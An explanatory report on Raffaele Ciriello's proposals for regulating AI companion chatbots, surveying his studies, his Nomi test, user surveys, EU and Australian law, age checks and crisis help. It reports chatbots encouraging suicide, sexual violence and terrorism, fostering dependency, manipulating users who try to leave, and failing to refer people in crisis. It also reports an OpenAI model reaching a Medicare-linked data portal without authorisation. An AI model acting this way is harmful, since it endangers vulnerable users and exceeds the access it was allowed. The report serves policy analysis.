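# Raffaele Ciriello's proposals for regulating AI companion apps

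## Ciriello's case for regulating companion apps

Raffaele Ciriello, an information systems researcher at the University of Sydney, argues that governments should regulate companion chatbots, which are AI programs sold as friends, romantic partners and confidants. He received his doctorate from the University of Zurich in 2017, according to his author page at Independent Australia, and studies the ethical dilemmas that new technologies create, a field he calls compassionate digital innovation. His profile at the Australian Institute of International Affairs lists more than 100 media commentaries and advice to government bodies, including Australia's online safety regulator. In *Compassionate Digital Innovation*, Ciriello, Mathiassen and colleagues (2026) object to the habit of treating digital harms as "unintended consequences" and see them as symptoms of deeper systemic problems. Accordingly,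 most of Ciriello's proposals put obligations on companies and require little of users.

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) defines companion chatbots as conversational agents designed for sustained social interaction, typically in the form of a persistent persona. Its examples are Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Nomi. Developers take a large language model, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT, and retrain or instruct it to keep to one character, remember personal details and express affection. Many add avatars and voices, and some offer romantic or sexual role-play. People also turn to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for company, so the category has no clear boundary. Replika passed 40 million users in 2025, according to Justice Everywhere's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, and Character.AI reportedly had nearly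 160,000 monthly users in Australia in June 2025, according to eSafety.

The eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) is Australia's independent online safety regulator. It administers the Online Safety Act 2021, which empowers it to demand information from online services, require enforceable codes of practice from industry, and investigate and block harmful content. Under the newest codes, services must limit children's exposure to pornography, self-harm material and violence. These codes took effect on 9 March 2026 and cover AI chatbots and companion services, according to eSafety's *From homework to heartache*. Ciriello published most of the articles making his case before that date.

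### How his position developed

In *The AI sexbot industry is just getting started* (16 October 2024), Ciriello (2024) compared the use of sexual chatbots to gambling. He did not consider users "entirely blameless", but he argued that the problem lies more with providers and that going after users was unlikely to work. His reason was that providers control the apps. They can alter or shut down a user's "partner", along with millions of others, at any moment, and the app records whatever the user tells it.

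A week later, Ciriello and Chen (2024) made more specific demands in *Humanising AI could lead us to dehumanise ourselves*. They pointed out that Replika advertised "the AI companion who cares" while telling users on its help page that the software was not sentient. They wanted lawmakers to prohibit exaggerated claims of "genuine empathy", fine companies that make them and shut down repeat offenders. Ciriello made these proposals about six months before the article that made him widely known on the subject.

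In April 2025, after testing the Nomi app, Ciriello published *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism*. He urged lawmakers to consider banning companions that foster emotional connections without essential safeguards, and named two: detecting mental health crises and directing users to professional help. Apps that adopted the safeguards would stay on the market, and he wrote that companions could "enrich our lives" under enforceable standards. He also called for large fines on providers whose chatbots incite illegal acts.

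By August 2025, Ciriello wanted new or updated laws to cover non-consensual impersonation, deceptive advertising, mental health crisis protocols, addictive gamification (game-like rewards that keep people using an app), and the privacy and safety of data, as McLennan (2025) reported in *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm*. He doubted that the Australian government would act in the next 10 or 20 years. This was too pessimistic, since Australia, New York and California all introduced enforceable rules for chatbots between August and November 2025, according to Fraser and colleagues. However, the Australian codes deal mainly with harmful material and don't cover much of his list.

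Ciriello's latest addition to his proposals is a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. He first called for one in February 2026, in a survey paper with Uri Gal and Ofir Turel. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, written with the legal scholar Henry Fraser and the psychologist Jessica Szczuka, followed in April and made an open-ended duty its main recommendation. Over eighteen months, his focus had moved from what companies claim about their chatbots, to what the chatbots produce, to the power companies gain over people attached to their products.

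### Replika and the loss of a feature

Ciriello's early evidence came from Replika, made by Luka. For *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* (2024), he and his co-authors used "dialectical inquiry", a method of searching material for contradictions. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), they analysed 118 social media posts, news articles, academic studies and press releases.

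Ciriello and his colleagues found three tensions. The first, which they call the companionship-alienation irony, is that an app may relieve loneliness during the conversation but increase it overall by drawing the user away from other people. The second, the autonomy-control paradox, is that users want autonomy in their relationship with the chatbot but also need its developer to impose ethical controls. The third, the utility-ethicality dilemma, is that the company has to choose between profit and principle when the two conflict. Documents of the kind they studied can show that people experience such conflicts and how they talk about them, but not how many users end up lonelier.

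Much of this material stems from early 2023, when Luka disabled Replika's erotic role-play after warnings from Italian regulators. According to Ciriello, more than half a million people had subscribed by then. Users called the change "the lobotomy". *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that people on a Replika forum with 60,000 members wrote that they felt heartbroken and "sexually rejected", and that some reported suicidal thoughts. In ABC News' *APS discusses AI chatbot companions with ABC*, Ciriello, who documented the fallout, compared the reaction to the loss of a human partner.

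Forum posts over-represent the most distressed users, so they can't show how common the harm was. They do show that some users were attached enough to grieve over a software update, and that one company could cause this grief for all of them at once. The episode is also awkward for advocates of regulation, because pressure from a regulator prompted the change. Fraser and colleagues accept this. They want providers and regulators to introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice, and they criticise companies for making major changes abruptly.

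### Two surveys of users

Reporters citing Ciriello's work most often use figures from a survey of 122 people, which was under peer review when ABC News described it in late 2024. About half of the respondents used their companions for friendship, roughly a third for sex or romance, and 19% for counselling. Respondents were in their mid-thirties on average, and 58% were men and 40% were married. In the initial results, 69% felt that the chatbot had affected their real-world relationships.

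That last number combines people who wanted more contact with other humans and people who wanted less, so it doesn't measure damage. ABC News did not give separate figures for the two groups.

The published version appears to be a conference paper by Ciriello, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A.I., All Too Human A.I*. Its abstract gives nearly the same division of uses (50% friends, 31% sexual partners, 19% counsellors) but lists different evidence: 18 interviews, 93 surveys and 166 social media posts. It includes neither the earlier sample size of 122 nor the 69% figure, and the earlier figures are best treated as preliminary. Even with a random sample of 122, the 69% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and these respondents were existing users who chose to answer. Their answers can't be used to estimate how common any pattern is among all users, or among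 people who tried an app and gave it up, or to establish that the chatbot caused the changes they described.

Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) then ran a larger survey for *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*. They questioned 277 active users, whom they recruited mainly in online Replika communities with Luka's permission and support. More than half talked to their companion several times a day. The researchers measured loneliness, emotional intimacy with the chatbot (one item reads "My AI companion cares deeply for me") and attachment style, which is how comfortable a person is with closeness. They wanted to know whether lonelier people form closer bonds with a chatbot, and whether this depends on attachment style.

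Across the whole group, lonelier people reported more intimacy, but the link was weak, because loneliness, age and sex together accounted for only 7.6% of the variation. The link was clearer among insecurely attached users, with a coefficient of 0.25. The researchers also report the reverse among securely attached users, for whom more loneliness went with less intimacy. The evidence for this is weaker than they imply in their summary, because the coefficient of −0.17 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.03, which includes zero. The strongest positive link was among users with an avoidant style, who usually keep their distance from others, but they made up only about 28 of the 277 users.

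Ciriello and colleagues use these results to argue for a duty of care and for safeguards suited to different users, on the ground that intimacy is concentrated among people who are already vulnerable. The survey supports part of this argument, but it measured closeness at one moment and did not measure dependency, exploitation or harm. They acknowledge the limits of a cross-sectional design and that their volunteers are likely to differ from other users. They also grant that their data "do not directly address governance or business models", which are the subject of their policy recommendations.

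### The Nomi test

Nomi is a companion app from the start-up Glimpse AI, which promoted it as "unfiltered". Early in 2025 a member of the public sent Ciriello documentation of harmful content from the app, so he tested it himself. He opened a free account with a false birth date and a disposable email address, and talked to the chatbot for less than 90 minutes. He said it complied with requests for help with sexual violence, suicide and terrorism, and escalated them. He later told McLennan that it had done so "without exception" and that he had passed his material to the police.

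Nomi's developers replied that anyone can "jailbreak" a major language model, or manipulate it into breaking its own rules, and that this was a bad-faith attempt to do so. They complained that they had been refused evidence. The Conversation, which published the article, had sent them a detailed summary but withheld the full transcript, citing the author's confidentiality and legal liability. The developers also described Nomi as an adults-only app and cited users who said it had saved their lives. In August 2025 the chief executive, Alex Cardinell, said that an update had since addressed many of the weaknesses and that the reports were "likely outdated".

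Although only one person ran the test, it is good evidence that in early 2025 the app lacked safeguards that would stop a determined user, since a single clear failure is enough to show that. The jailbreak defence does not fully answer this, because safeguards exist for people who push against them, and Ciriello describes no technical skill beyond making requests in the ordinary web interface. The "adults-only" defence is weaker still, because Google's store rated the app for ages 12 and over and the app accepted an invented birth date. A year later, eSafety reviewed Nomi, Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI and found that most of them relied on users to declare their own ages, according to CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*.

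The test does not show how often Nomi produces such material for people who are not trying to obtain it. Ciriello wrote that Character.AI and Replika at least have some filters, but he reported no comparable test of either, so his suggestion that Nomi may be the worst companion app is based on his impression. Other researchers cannot repeat the test without a public transcript.

He is not the only person to have reported the problem. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1041* groups his test with the earlier case of Al Nowatzki, who had been using Nomi for five months when his companion told him in January 2025 to kill himself and explained how. The database also lists a similar allegation from an Australian user, dated September 2025, a month after Cardinell called the problem outdated, though one more report is not enough to show how well the update works.

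### Deaths and violent incidents

Ciriello's articles also rely on cases in which users came to harm or planned to harm others. The April 2025 article cites two. In the first, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, killed himself after an intense romantic involvement with a Character.AI chatbot. He died in February 2024, but the article wrongly dates his death to October, when his mother's lawsuit made the case public. In the second, police arrested Jaswant Chail with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, after he had discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a companion he had created on Replika.

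In August 2025 Ciriello added two cases to the list. In one, a Belgian father took his own life after conversations with a chatbot, which Fraser and colleagues identify as one on Chai. In the other, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a teenager to kill his parents, which he did not do. Fraser and colleagues add cases involving general-purpose assistants, including those of Adam Raine, who died after long exchanges with ChatGPT during a period of acute distress, and a man who killed his mother and then himself.

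In the August interview, Ciriello said of these cases that chatbots "persuaded" people to act. The 2026 paper is more careful, stating that the incidents "do not establish general causality" between companion chatbots and extreme outcomes. It describes them as sentinel events, a medical term for rare and serious incidents that expose a possible fault in a system. The recurring features it identifies are emotionally intense conversation, reinforcement of harmful or delusional beliefs, and the absence of any interruption or referral to human help.

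This is the sounder way to use them, because each of these people had a life outside the chat, some were seriously unwell, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. On violence, the extremism research network GNET compares chatbots with video games, which research has not found to make the average player more violent. GNET suggests the same may be true of chatbots, but that a badly safeguarded one could still push a person with severe mental health problems into violence.

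Fraser and colleagues also argue from scale. They apply a figure of 0.15% from OpenAI to some 800 million users and arrive at more than a million suicide-related conversations a week on ChatGPT. The number shows how many people bring such thoughts to a chatbot, but not how many of them the chatbot made better or worse.

### Evidence that companions help

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. About 63% reported at least one benefit. Most did not mention any effect on their human relationships, but among those who did, roughly three times as many said that Replika had stimulated those relationships as said that it had displaced them.

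Chai's chief executive, William Beauchamp, used this study to defend his own product to ABC News, whose report placed it in the journal *Nature*. *Author Correction* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) confirms that it appeared in *npj Mental Health Research*. More importantly, the survey had no comparison group and relied on users' self-reports, and Maples and colleagues caution that, because of selection bias, further study is needed before drawing conclusions. It also concerned Replika as it was in late 2021, when the app included dialogues by clinical psychologists and immediately referred users who typed words associated with suicide or abuse to a crisis line. The most striking evidence for companion apps therefore comes from a product that had a version of the safeguards Ciriello wants the law to require. Many apps seem to fall short of that. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe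 for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, cites a test of 29 commercial chatbot agents in which none responded adequately to a crisis.

The short-term evidence on loneliness is better because it includes experiments. In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, both after a single session and over a week. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the relief was greater than from watching YouTube or writing a journal, about equal to that from talking to a human stranger, and came from the sense of "feeling heard". The same review describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The comparison was not quite even, however, because the human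 pairs had first met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions.

Ciriello accepts that companions can relieve loneliness for a while, but he worries about their effects over months and years. The best recent evidence modestly supports this concern. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and to confide in it more. Heavier use at follow-up was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. The companionship-alienation irony would predict this pattern.

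The associations are small. The indirect links between early use and later well-being were between −0.02 and −0.03 in standardised units, where 1 would be a perfect correspondence, and early use had no significant direct link with later well-being. An average effect that small is weak grounds for banning anything, but it can hide differences between users. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that effects vary substantially with age, attachment style and pattern of use. The direction of cause is also unsettled. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so some participants may have become unhappy first, then seen less of other people and turned to the chatbot instead.

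## Companion apps under the EU AI Act and Australia's proposed AI guardrails

When Ciriello published his Nomi test in April 2025, the Australian government was considering "mandatory guardrails", binding obligations for high-risk AI. He asked whether a companion app would count as high-risk. Laws of this kind sort AI systems by risk and put the heaviest duties, such as risk assessment, testing and human oversight, only on providers of high-risk systems. If companion apps fall outside that class, a company can sell one without first checking how it responds to a suicidal user.

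Companion apps appear to have small average effects on users, but the worst reported outcomes are deaths. The evidence on harm therefore doesn't settle how to classify the apps, and lawmakers have to decide whether the average effects or the worst outcomes matter more. The European Union decided in advance, with a fixed list of high-risk uses.

### An adults-only companion under the EU AI Act

In the EU, a company selling an adults-only romantic companion app with a sexual role-play mode first has to check the app against Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans some practices outright.

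Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. All of these conditions must be met, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so it can apply even if the company did not intend the distortion.

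Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that under both bans the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion".

Sexual role-play alone would probably breach neither ban, because an adult who knowingly chooses it has not been deceived. But if the chatbot pleaded with users whenever they tried to leave, and discouraged a suicidal user from calling a friend, a regulator could argue that the app manipulates people and that serious harm is likely. The second ban would be harder to use. Loneliness is not among the listed vulnerabilities, so the regulator would have to show that the user was a child who got past the age check, that the user had a disability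 such as a long-term mental illness, or that isolation is a "specific social situation".

If the app passes Article 5, the next step is to check whether it is high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, but not companionship. A voice mode might change the result, because the annex includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data such as the sound of a voice. Inferring a user's mood from typed text does not count. The app could also be high-risk under a separate route for regulated products if the company sold it as a medical device for treating depression. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, so a general entry for companion apps would probably need new legislation.

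That leaves Article 50, which requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI, no later than their first interaction. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to AI companions. The duty does not apply where the AI is obvious to the average consumer, an exception that the maker of an app sold as an "AI girlfriend" might try to use.

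This is why Fraser and colleagues write that companion chatbots were treated as "low-risk" and subject "only to basic transparency obligations". That correctly describes the routine duties on an ordinary companion app, but it understates Article 5's ban on harmful manipulation, which already applied when they wrote and carries the Act's highest fines. However, a regulator generally needs evidence of manipulation and likely harm before it can use Article 5. For most companion apps, the Act imposes nothing between that ban and the transparency obligations, and in particular does not require providers to assess and test the product before selling it.

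An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable. The dates relevant to the example come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Date | What applies | Effect on the example app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | No duties yet |
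| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans | No harmful manipulation or exploitation |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 | Users must know they are talking to AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content from older systems | Limits on image generation; machine-readable marks on output |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III, delayed from August 2026 | None, unless the app recognises emotions from biometric data |
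| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, delayed from August 2027 | None, unless the app is such a product |

The new bans cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A company whose app generates images during role-play would have to stop users from digitally undressing real people in photographs. The amendment did not add companion apps to the high-risk list.

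In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents consent. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), recommends age verification for companions and asks for the AI Act to recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation, even without physical harm. The Act's preamble already mentions psychological health when explaining significant harm, so this change would partly be a clarification. It would still help, because dependency usually builds up over months and is hard to present as a single distorted decision.

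### Nomi and the Google Play store

Ciriello also wrote in April 2025 that Nomi had left the Google Play store for European users when the AI Act took effect. The Act is unlikely to have required this. If he meant August 2024, when the Act entered into force, its bans did not apply for another six months. If he meant February 2025, when the bans began to apply, leaving one store would not have made a banned app legal, because the bans cover every app on the EU market, including those that people open in a browser.

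Google or Nomi's developer may have removed the app early out of caution, but the timing alone doesn't rule out a commercial decision or a dispute over the store's own rules. The removal is therefore not good evidence that the Act keeps unsafe companions off the market.

### Australia's mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) opened a four-week consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Its proposals paper set out ten guardrails, including risk management, testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU lists high-risk uses, whereas the paper proposed judging each use on principles covering the risk to people's rights, physical or mental health and legal position, the risk to society more widely, and how severe and extensive the harm could be. It also proposed treating the most capable general-purpose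 models as high-risk whatever their use.

Weeks later, after news broke of Sewell Setzer's death, Henry Fraser argued that companion chatbots belonged in the high-risk class. Many of their users are children and teenagers, he wrote, and companies have marketed some of the apps to people who are lonely or mentally ill. The chatbots' output is unpredictable and can be manipulative. He didn't think a label could manage these risks, since people attribute human traits to a chatbot even when they know what it is. He wanted the guardrails to cover companion apps and the general-purpose models they run on. He also wanted regulators to have an "off switch", the power to remove harmful systems from the market, because a system that looks low-risk at first may turn out not to be.

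This argument is strong under the Australian principles. A risk to mental health that occasionally ends in death fits the proposed test well, whereas it had no obvious place on the EU's list. Fraser conceded that nobody knew how many people were in dangerous relationships with chatbots, so his case depends much more on how severe the harm can be than on how common it is. Under a test based on principles, however, a small developer may not know whether the law applies to its app until a regulator or court decides.

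The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had reviewed existing law for gaps. In its interim report of August 2025, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and warned that badly designed rules would discourage investment and adoption. It argued that many AI harms are familiar ones that existing law already covers. It wanted the government to fix any gaps with rules that apply to any technology where possible, and to write AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

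*Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), by the American technology think tank ITIF, had made a similar case. ITIF wanted goals for each sector and rules based on demonstrated risks, and doubted that more rules would increase trust once an adequate baseline was in place.

The economic argument is stronger for AI in general than for companion apps. The gains the Commission describes come largely from businesses producing more with the same resources, and a rule for virtual romantic partners would put little of that at risk. The Commission's advice to look for gaps in existing regulation first is harder to dismiss, because a broad high-risk regime could burden hospitals and banks, which already have regulators, to reach a few apps that don't.

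The government sided with the Commission. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology*, the government's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 confirmed that Australia would not pursue a standalone AI statute. The department's page *Keep Australians safe* describes the alternative as applying existing legislation and adding targeted laws as harms emerge. Australia therefore abandoned the high-risk classification before deciding whether it covered companion apps.

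There is a good case for this approach. Australian consumer law already prohibits misleading conduct, which could cover advertising that a chatbot genuinely cares, and privacy law limits what companies may do with users' confessions. The Online Safety Act let eSafety regulate chatbots through industry codes, which took effect about 21 months before the EU's main high-risk rules are due. The EU's delay resulted partly from its more ambitious design. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and had published only one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

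Most existing law applies after someone has been misled or hurt, and each regulator sees only its own part of the problem. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* calls the reliance on older legislation a "structural gamble" because of this division among regulators. A companion app can comply with rules on advertising, privacy and explicit content and still make a user dependent on it.

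The Australian government's safety priorities in July 2026 included a digital duty of care, and Parliament passed one in November that covers AI chatbot providers, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for AI developers and a new regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists independent evaluation of models, security controls and rapid incident reporting among the obligations. The announcement followed a review of AI cyber breaches, which the government had commissioned after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system.

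The announced duties differ from the 2024 guardrails. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that they would apply to "frontier AI companies", which the government defines as developers of the most advanced models, and that the government has set no date for a bill. The duties probably wouldn't cover a small company that builds a companion on someone else's model. They would cover OpenAI, but they concern security and safety testing and don't mention emotional dependence. Fraser responded the next day that Australians may remain unprotected from AI harms that are already widespread and serious.

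### Which chatbots count as companions

Laws that do not use the high-risk label must still define which products they cover. Fraser and colleagues explain that New York and California both regulate companion chatbots as a category and exempt customer service bots and internal productivity tools. California also exempts most video game characters and standalone voice-activated devices.

New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance, while California exempts only those "used only for" such purposes. People use ChatGPT both to write reports and to talk about break-ups, so California's law appears to cover it, but its status in New York is unclear. Because New York's exemption depends partly on marketing, a company's advertising can influence whether the law covers its product. Fraser and colleagues want the ambiguity resolved by including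 general-purpose assistants, because several of the most serious cases involved them.

The Australian industry code that Fraser and colleagues analyse covers "designated internet services" according to their capacity to generate or give access to harmful material. Besides chatbots, it applies to pornography sites, pro-suicide sites and file-hosting services such as Dropbox. It also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to follow it. The adults-only app and ChatGPT are both covered, whatever their makers call them. The weakness of this approach is that a companion can foster dependency without producing anything sexual or violent. Fraser and colleagues therefore recommend that a law cover both products that simulate companionship and products that can generate harmful content.

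A law limited to dedicated companion apps would miss most children who use AI for personal or social reasons. *Talking to machines*, eSafety's 2026 survey of almost 2,000 Australians aged 10 to 17, found that 78% had used an AI assistant, most commonly ChatGPT, while relatively few had used a dedicated companion. Among those who had used either, 54% had done so for personal or social reasons, such as talking about feelings or having someone to chat with. That is at least two in five of all the children surveyed. The figure doesn't show how many children need protection from forming an attachment to AI, because a child can ask it for advice without becoming attached.

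The United Kingdom now faces the same problem. In June 2026 its government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and said it would restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) argues that romance is the wrong target. He and Vian Bakir screened 1,279 British teenagers in 2025 and found that about 79% had used an AI companion. Of the 1,009 users they surveyed, 78% reported using ChatGPT. The most common reason for use was getting advice, and the least common was romance and sex, at around 5%.

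The British and Australian figures seem to conflict mainly because the surveys define "companion" differently. McStay and Bakir count ChatGPT as a companion when a teenager uses it as one, while eSafety counts it as an assistant. Both surveys suggest that most young people who confide in AI do so through a mainstream product.

McStay's evidence is about how common each use is, but a rare use can still be the most dangerous. Sewell Setzer's relationship with his chatbot was romantic, and in McStay's own survey 7% of users were withdrawing into their relationships with AI. A ban on sexual role-play for minors may therefore be worthwhile even if it affects few of them. McStay's criticism is stronger against a law that bans only this role-play, because a chatbot that avoids romance can still tell a lonely teenager that nobody else understands them.

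He accepts that a broader rule is hard to write, because a well-funded developer could argue that its product falls just outside any definition of "companionship" or "emotional support". He proposes regulating "emulated empathy" instead, meaning technology that appears to care about a person without feeling anything. The term comes from a technical standard that the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026, and McStay chaired the group that wrote it. This definition would cover both ChatGPT and the adults-only app, but it would also cover almost any assistant with a warm manner. Legislators who adopted it would still have to decide which of those products need more than a notice.

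## Age checks, crisis help and limits on manipulative design

Fraser and colleagues divide safeguards for companion chatbots into "locks and blocks" and relational measures. A lock keeps out certain users, usually children, and a block stops the chatbot from producing certain material, such as instructions for suicide. Relational measures address harm that builds up between a user and a chatbot over time, such as dependency. Fraser and colleagues support both kinds of safeguard and argue that existing laws do too little to provide relational measures.

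### Age checks under the Australian Code

The Australian Code leaves the first decision to the provider. Under eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), a company whose chatbot can generate restricted material must assess how likely Australian children are to generate it. The company rates five categories separately: pornography, high-impact descriptions of sex, self-harm material, high-impact violence, and instructions for killing or seriously injuring someone. It must do this in writing, using people with relevant expertise, and consider who is likely to use the service and what controls it already has. Its duties in each category depend on the rating:

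- High risk: the company must check ages and keep children away from the material, or out of the service altogether, where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable.
- Medium risk: the company may either do the same or use content safeguards, which means preventing the chatbot from generating the material, testing it regularly and fixing what the tests reveal.
- Low risk: none of the Code's measures for generating material apply.

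Companies had six months from the Code's start in March 2026 to complete a first assessment. A company can also avoid this set of duties if its controls make the risk of restricted material "immaterial". eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) says the company has to show that its chatbot is very unlikely to produce any such material, because the consequences are almost always significant.

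The adults-only romantic app described earlier has a sexual role-play mode, and the company can't filter out explicit descriptions without removing the mode it sells. If the app only asks for a birth date, children can get in by typing an adult's. eSafety's guidance also lists "virtual girlfriend apps" as more likely to be high-risk. The company would therefore probably have to check that users are at least 18. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, it may check either at login or when someone tries to reach the explicit material. If it checks only at the explicit material, a 15-year-old can still use the rest of the app, including for affectionate, non-explicit conversation.

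If the company rates its risk for self-harm material as medium, it can either filter that material or put the whole app behind the age check. If it chooses the age check, this part of the Code does not also require it to filter the material for adults who pass. Separate standards on unlawful material cover the most extreme content for users of all ages. The Code is mainly designed to protect children, but the Belgian father who died after talking to a chatbot on Chai was an adult.

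eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) accept several kinds of age check: matching a photo ID, estimating age from a face, credit card checks, a parent's confirmation and AI estimates based on other data. Asking users for their age is not enough on its own, so the sign-up process that Ciriello passed with a false birth date would no longer satisfy the rules for a high-risk service. eSafety sets no minimum accuracy, and a company does not breach the Code merely because some children get around its checks.

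### Objections to age checks

*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which eSafety published in March 2026, covers July to September 2025, before the Code applied, and is based on the companies' own answers to the regulator. eSafety found that none of the four services examined had robust age checks. Character.AI, the most popular of them among Australian children, has since introduced age assurance in Australia and removed the chat function for under-18s. eSafety also reports that Nomi promised further age checks, Chai limited chat to paying subscribers and Chub AI withdrew from Australia.

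ITIF opposes age checks for all users. In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Alex Ambrose argues that ID checks force adults to reveal their identities and exclude those without government ID, while children often find ways around bans. She also doubts that companies can decide consistently what counts as a "sexual conversation", and asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation would.

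The Australian rules meet some of these objections. eSafety warns that a company that accepts only government ID will probably fail the requirement to consider fairness, and it does not expect companies to keep personal information as a record of each check. Estimating age from a face or account behaviour requires no document but introduces errors. ITIF cites a 99.3% success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds at Yoti, a large age-estimation company, but that figure does not show how many young adults the software mistakes for children.

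ITIF's alternative is a "child flag", a setting on a phone or computer that tells apps the user is underage. Parents would set it once per device, and apps with restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. This would collect much less data, and adults would not have to prove anything. But the flag is optional, so it would do least for children whose parents don't know about it or don't supervise their devices.

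Another objection is that age limits treat young people as incapable of making their own decisions. Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues, in *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, point out that a British 17-year-old may legally have sex but, under the government's plan, could not role-play a romance with a chatbot. Members of the youth advisory group they worked with, aged 16 to 24, thought AI romance could be harmful but was unlikely in their own lives. They worried more about relying on AI for emotional support and trusting answers that only sound expert. The group is not a representative sample, but its view is consistent with McStay's finding that few British teenagers use AI for romance.

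Fraser and colleagues reply that excluding children matters less with chatbots than with social media, because children can still use chatbots that have adequate safeguards or lower risks. The Code supports this, since it lets a medium-risk service stay open to children if it filters its output. But a company may find it cheaper to shut children out than to build a safer version, and the Code doesn't require it to offer them any alternative. Character.AI ended chat for minors, and Chub AI left the country.

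### Help for suicidal users

New York and California now require crisis detection and referral to professional help, the two safeguards Ciriello asked for in April 2025. The Australian Code requires much less, though its age rules are stricter.

| Rules | What the provider does about suicidal users |
|---|---|
| Australian Code | High-risk services must have a place for safety information that includes how to contact counselling services |
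| New York law | Must detect and respond to suicidal ideation or self-harm, including by referring the user to crisis services |
| California law | Must do the same, and publish its protocol |
| OpenAI's own policy | Tries to detect distress, offers crisis resources, switches to another model and can alert a child's parents |

eSafety has said that the codes require companion chatbots to provide "appropriate crisis and mental health information and services". The duty in the text is narrower. A high-risk provider has to make contact details available, and the guidance suggests pop-up notices without requiring them. Nothing in this duty makes the provider detect that a particular user is suicidal. Australia's code for search engines is more direct, since anyone who searches for suicide must see a referral to a support service as the first result. A person who types the same words into a companion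 app has no such guarantee.

Content filters don't ensure that users in crisis get help. The Code defines self-harm material as content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. If a user describes a plan to die and the chatbot answers affectionately and changes the subject, it has probably produced nothing the Code restricts, even though the user got no help.

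The eSafety findings show why a specific duty would matter. Of the four services, only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chai and Nomi did not, and Chub AI did not check for such messages. Nomi still had this gap in a reporting period that ran until the end of September 2025, despite the update its chief executive had cited in August. Nomi later told eSafety that it had made or planned improvements to its detection of self-harm material.

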